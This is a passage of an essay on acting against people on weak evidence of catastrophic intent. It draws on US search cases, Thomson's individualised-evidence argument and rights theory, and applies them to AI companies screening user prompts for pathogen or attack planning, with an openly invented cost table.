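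For now, his argument best supports the modest steps at the end of his paper, such as tighter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers and background checks in certain laboratories. These apply to a whole class of customers or jobs, so they don't require suspicion of any individual. In a footnote to the passage on detention, he also mentions the milder policy of barring people suspected on weak evidence only from the equipment and materials an attack would need. DNA sellers already treat customers who cannot show a legitimate need in much the same way.

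### Guns, bombs and subway bags

US courts have had to decide whether a more dangerous crime justifies a search on weaker evidence. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective saw two men repeatedly walk past a shop window and look in. He suspected a robbery, patted them down and found guns. The trial court distinguished a pat-down for weapons from a full search for evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the pat-down. The Supreme Court's opinion, excerpted by the National Constitution Center, also sets out the police's case for flexible responses, "graduated in relation to the amount of information they possess".

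*Terry* took the risk of severe harm into account by requiring only reasonable suspicion, less than probable cause, when an officer has reason to fear that someone is armed and dangerous. Florida later asked the Court to lower the standard further. In 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Two officers found three black youths there, one in a plaid shirt and none doing anything unusual. They frisked all three and found a gun on the one in plaid, who was 15.

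In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), Justice Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous Court that the search was unlawful. Finding the gun made no difference, because the test is what the officers knew before they searched. The caller had described the boy correctly, but anyone who walked past the bus stop could have done that. A tip has to be reliable about the crime as well as the person's identity. Ten years earlier, the Court had accepted an anonymous tip about cocaine because the caller had correctly predicted where a woman would go, but it called even that a "close case".

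Florida and the federal government wanted an exception for guns. In its *Florida v. J.L.* brief, the Justice Department argued that officers should weigh the nature and immediacy of the threat along with the quality of the tip, and gave the example of a man reported to be carrying a bomb outside a courthouse. Ginsburg agreed that "extraordinary dangers sometimes justify unusual precautions", but refused the exception because anyone could have an enemy searched by making a false call about a gun. The exception would also soon have covered anonymous tips about drugs, because courts often assume that drug dealers carry guns.

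Her point about false calls shows that the formula is wrong to treat *p* as fixed. If police act on weaker evidence when the accusation is graver, malicious callers will make graver accusations, and a typical tip will be less likely to be true. AI screening has the same weakness. If one question about a pathogen were enough for a police visit, anyone who got hold of a colleague's login could use it to send police to that colleague.

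The Court did not decide whether a report of a bomb must be as reliable as a report of a gun, or whether officials at airports and schools, where people expect less privacy, may search on weaker information. People who want a lower standard for catastrophic threats can fairly cite that passage as leaving room for one, but the Court did not create one.

Courts have been more willing to allow searches that single nobody out. In July 2005, after bombings on London's transport system, New York police began searching the bags of randomly chosen subway passengers. Five passengers sued, arguing, according to Gotham Gazette, that nobody had shown the searches to be effective and that there was no imminent threat. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the programme fell under the "special needs" exception, which lets the government search without individual suspicion for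 certain purposes other than ordinary law enforcement. NYCLU reports in *MacWade v. Kelly (Challenging the NYPD’s subway bag-search program)* that the police searched tens of thousands of people without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

The two decisions are more compatible than they first appear. Police may look briefly into a random passenger's bag because a bomb could do so much harm, but the danger of a gun does not let them single out a boy at a bus stop on a worthless tip. This roughly matches the formula's result. Severe potential harm can justify a light check that anyone might face, but singling out a person requires evidence about that person.

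Subway bag searches are an imperfect comparison for scanning everyone's prompts. A passenger could avoid the search by leaving the subway, so the city called the searches voluntary. Levy doubts that a passenger consents freely when police officers surround her and nobody has explained her rights. Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving the subway, at least while competitors don't scan. But a company may store the prompts, whereas an officer who searches a bag normally keeps no copy of its contents. A government that required the scans mainly to produce criminal cases would also have trouble using the special needs exception.

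### Thomson on individualised evidence

Courts' reluctance to act on general facts about a group has puzzled philosophers, because such facts can make guilt quite probable. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town and Green Cab runs the rest. There is thus a 60 percent chance that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident, and civil courts normally require only a probability above 50 percent. Yet most people would hesitate to make Red Cab pay. In a criminal version, two men independently fire at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. Convicting the first man of murder seems wrong, even though there is a 95 percent chance that he fired the fatal pellet.

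Thomson suggests that individualised evidence has a causal link to the fact it is used to prove. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why she says so. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such link to the accident. A jury that relied on it would be right only by luck, and Thomson thinks it unjust to impose liability by luck. Individualised evidence doesn't have to make guilt more probable than other evidence does, and statistics can count as individualised. For example, an intention to discriminate could explain both why a firm's workforce looks nothing like the local population and why the firm refused to hire a particular applicant.

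Her distinction sorts the signals in AI screening quite well. Nationality is like Red Cab's market share, since a plan to attack does not cause someone to be Russian. A message about buying a rifle is more like the witness's testimony, because a plan could explain why the user wrote it. The message may still be weak evidence if many people without plans write similar things. The watchlist's exception for relatives of suspects relies on evidence like the market share.

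But Thomson was writing about verdicts, and a company that asks a user to explain a question has not reached one. Prevention also needs accurate predictions, and eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. A screener who ignored all statistics about groups might miss more attackers and bother more innocent people. Ross notes that psychologists have found that people who are not philosophers also distrust bare statistics, and that Thomson's explanation for this distrust is one of many.

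Thomson's argument could also apply to prevention. She holds that the more the loss from wrongly relying on a claim exceeds the loss from wrongly failing to rely on it, the surer a person must be before vouching for the claim. Criminal juries must be very sure because convicting an innocent person is a very great loss. Telephoning an innocent customer is a small loss compared with missing an epidemic. On this reasoning, a group fact might be enough to justify the call, but not a ban or an arrest.

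### Rights as limits

Another objection is that some rights should not be weighed in the calculation at all. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which normally override arguments about the general good. Robert Nozick treated them as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person however much others would gain. On either view, a government may not jail an innocent person just because jailing a thousand people like him would prevent one attack.

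The usual reply to rights-based objections is to imagine a worse attack. The people a pandemic would kill have rights too, and it seems perverse to let millions die to spare one person from a week in custody. Dworkin accepted that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe, and Nozick left the question open. Waldron is less willing to make an exception for torture. He says some opponents of torture refuse to discuss ticking-bomb cases because officials then apply the answers to cases where nobody knows whether there is a bomb.

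Refusing to violate someone's rights, even to prevent a catastrophe, is easier to defend when the evidence is thin. An exception for catastrophes makes sense if the violation really would prevent one. But when a suspect has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker, the violation almost certainly prevents nothing, and the government would have to violate the rights of about 100,000 such suspects to expect one success. A person who would accept one violation to save a city need not accept 100,000.

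The objection from rights is weaker against milder forms of AI screening. Nobody has a general right to an answer from a particular company's model, and a company that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen does not wrong the person who asked. The objection is much stronger when a company secretly gives a private conversation to the police, or when a government bars someone from every flight. Nozick also thought that people who protect themselves by forbidding others a risky activity should compensate those they disadvantage. A company could follow this principle cheaply by refunding customers it suspends by mistake, which would also give it a reason to make fewer mistakes.

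### Mild, reversible and reviewable

Several of these writers point towards a middle position, in which a company or government may act on weak evidence if the response is mild, reversible and open to review. In his concurrence in *J.L.*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that an anonymous tip might justify "a proportionate police response" if something supported it, such as the caller having been right on two previous nights. He also suggested that police who receive unreliable tips could trace the call and send a car to the telephone.

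A response to thin evidence is not justified just because it is mild, since it may achieve little. The table applies the formula to a harm of $10 billion, with invented costs and effects.

| Response | Cost (*C*) | Share of harm averted (*e*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one answer | $2 | 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ask what the answer is for and confirm it | $50 | 1% | 1 in 2 million |
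| Suspend the account for a week | $1,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Send police to the person's home | $20,000 | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |

With these numbers, asking a question requires less evidence than withholding an answer because it works much better, even though it is more burdensome. A police visit also requires less evidence than a suspension, which is the reverse of what the middle position recommends. Different guesses would change the order. But the formula doesn't automatically require less evidence for milder responses, so anyone who thinks a police visit should require better evidence than a suspension is relying on something else, such as rights or the burdens that appear only at scale.

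Trying the mild response first risks letting an attacker avoid suspension. Suppose 1,000 flagged users include one would-be attacker, and suspending all of them costs $1 million. Questioning everyone first, at $50 each, and suspending only those who give poor answers might clear 90 percent of the innocent users and reduce the total to about $150,000. But suppose the attacker has a 20 percent chance of passing the questioning. If he were certain to cause $10 billion in harm, and suspending him would avert 0.5 percent of it, as in the table, that chance would add an expected loss of $10 million, far more than the $850,000 saved. If he has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, the expected loss falls to $1,000, and questioning first is clearly better. The case for starting with questions is stronger when a suspect is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and for nearly all flagged users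 that chance is tiny.

Whether a response is reversible depends on who is affected and what happens to the records. A week's suspension does lasting damage to some customers. A user can't withdraw a quiet report to the government, even though it seems mild at first.

Review has to be quick, and the reviewer has to be able to change the result. Rahinah Ibrahim waited nearly nine years to learn that she had been put on the US no-fly list because an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form. People also have to know what happened to them before they can ask for a review. They will notice a refusal or suspension, but they may not learn of a police referral unless someone tells them. Notifying them once the police have closed the case would at least let an innocent person correct the record.

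Mild measures can also add up for the same people. An emigrant may face extra questions from her bank, an identity check from a chatbot and a search at the airport, all because of the same innocent facts, even though each response is small on its own. A company can reduce the burden by recording that someone has given a good explanation and not asking again for the same reason. Separate organizations could do this only by sharing more information about people.

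The middle position works least well when there is no time to wait. If someone writes that he will release a pathogen at a railway station tonight, the company should call the police rather than ask him to explain himself, even if it thinks he is probably joking. Sunstein's option is worth keeping open only if somebody can still use it later, and here nobody could. A vague question about growing a virus may concern an even greater harm, but the person asking usually still needs materials, a laboratory and months of work, so the company can ask first and sellers will have further chances to notice him. A ban may remove some of those chances, as happened when OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account.
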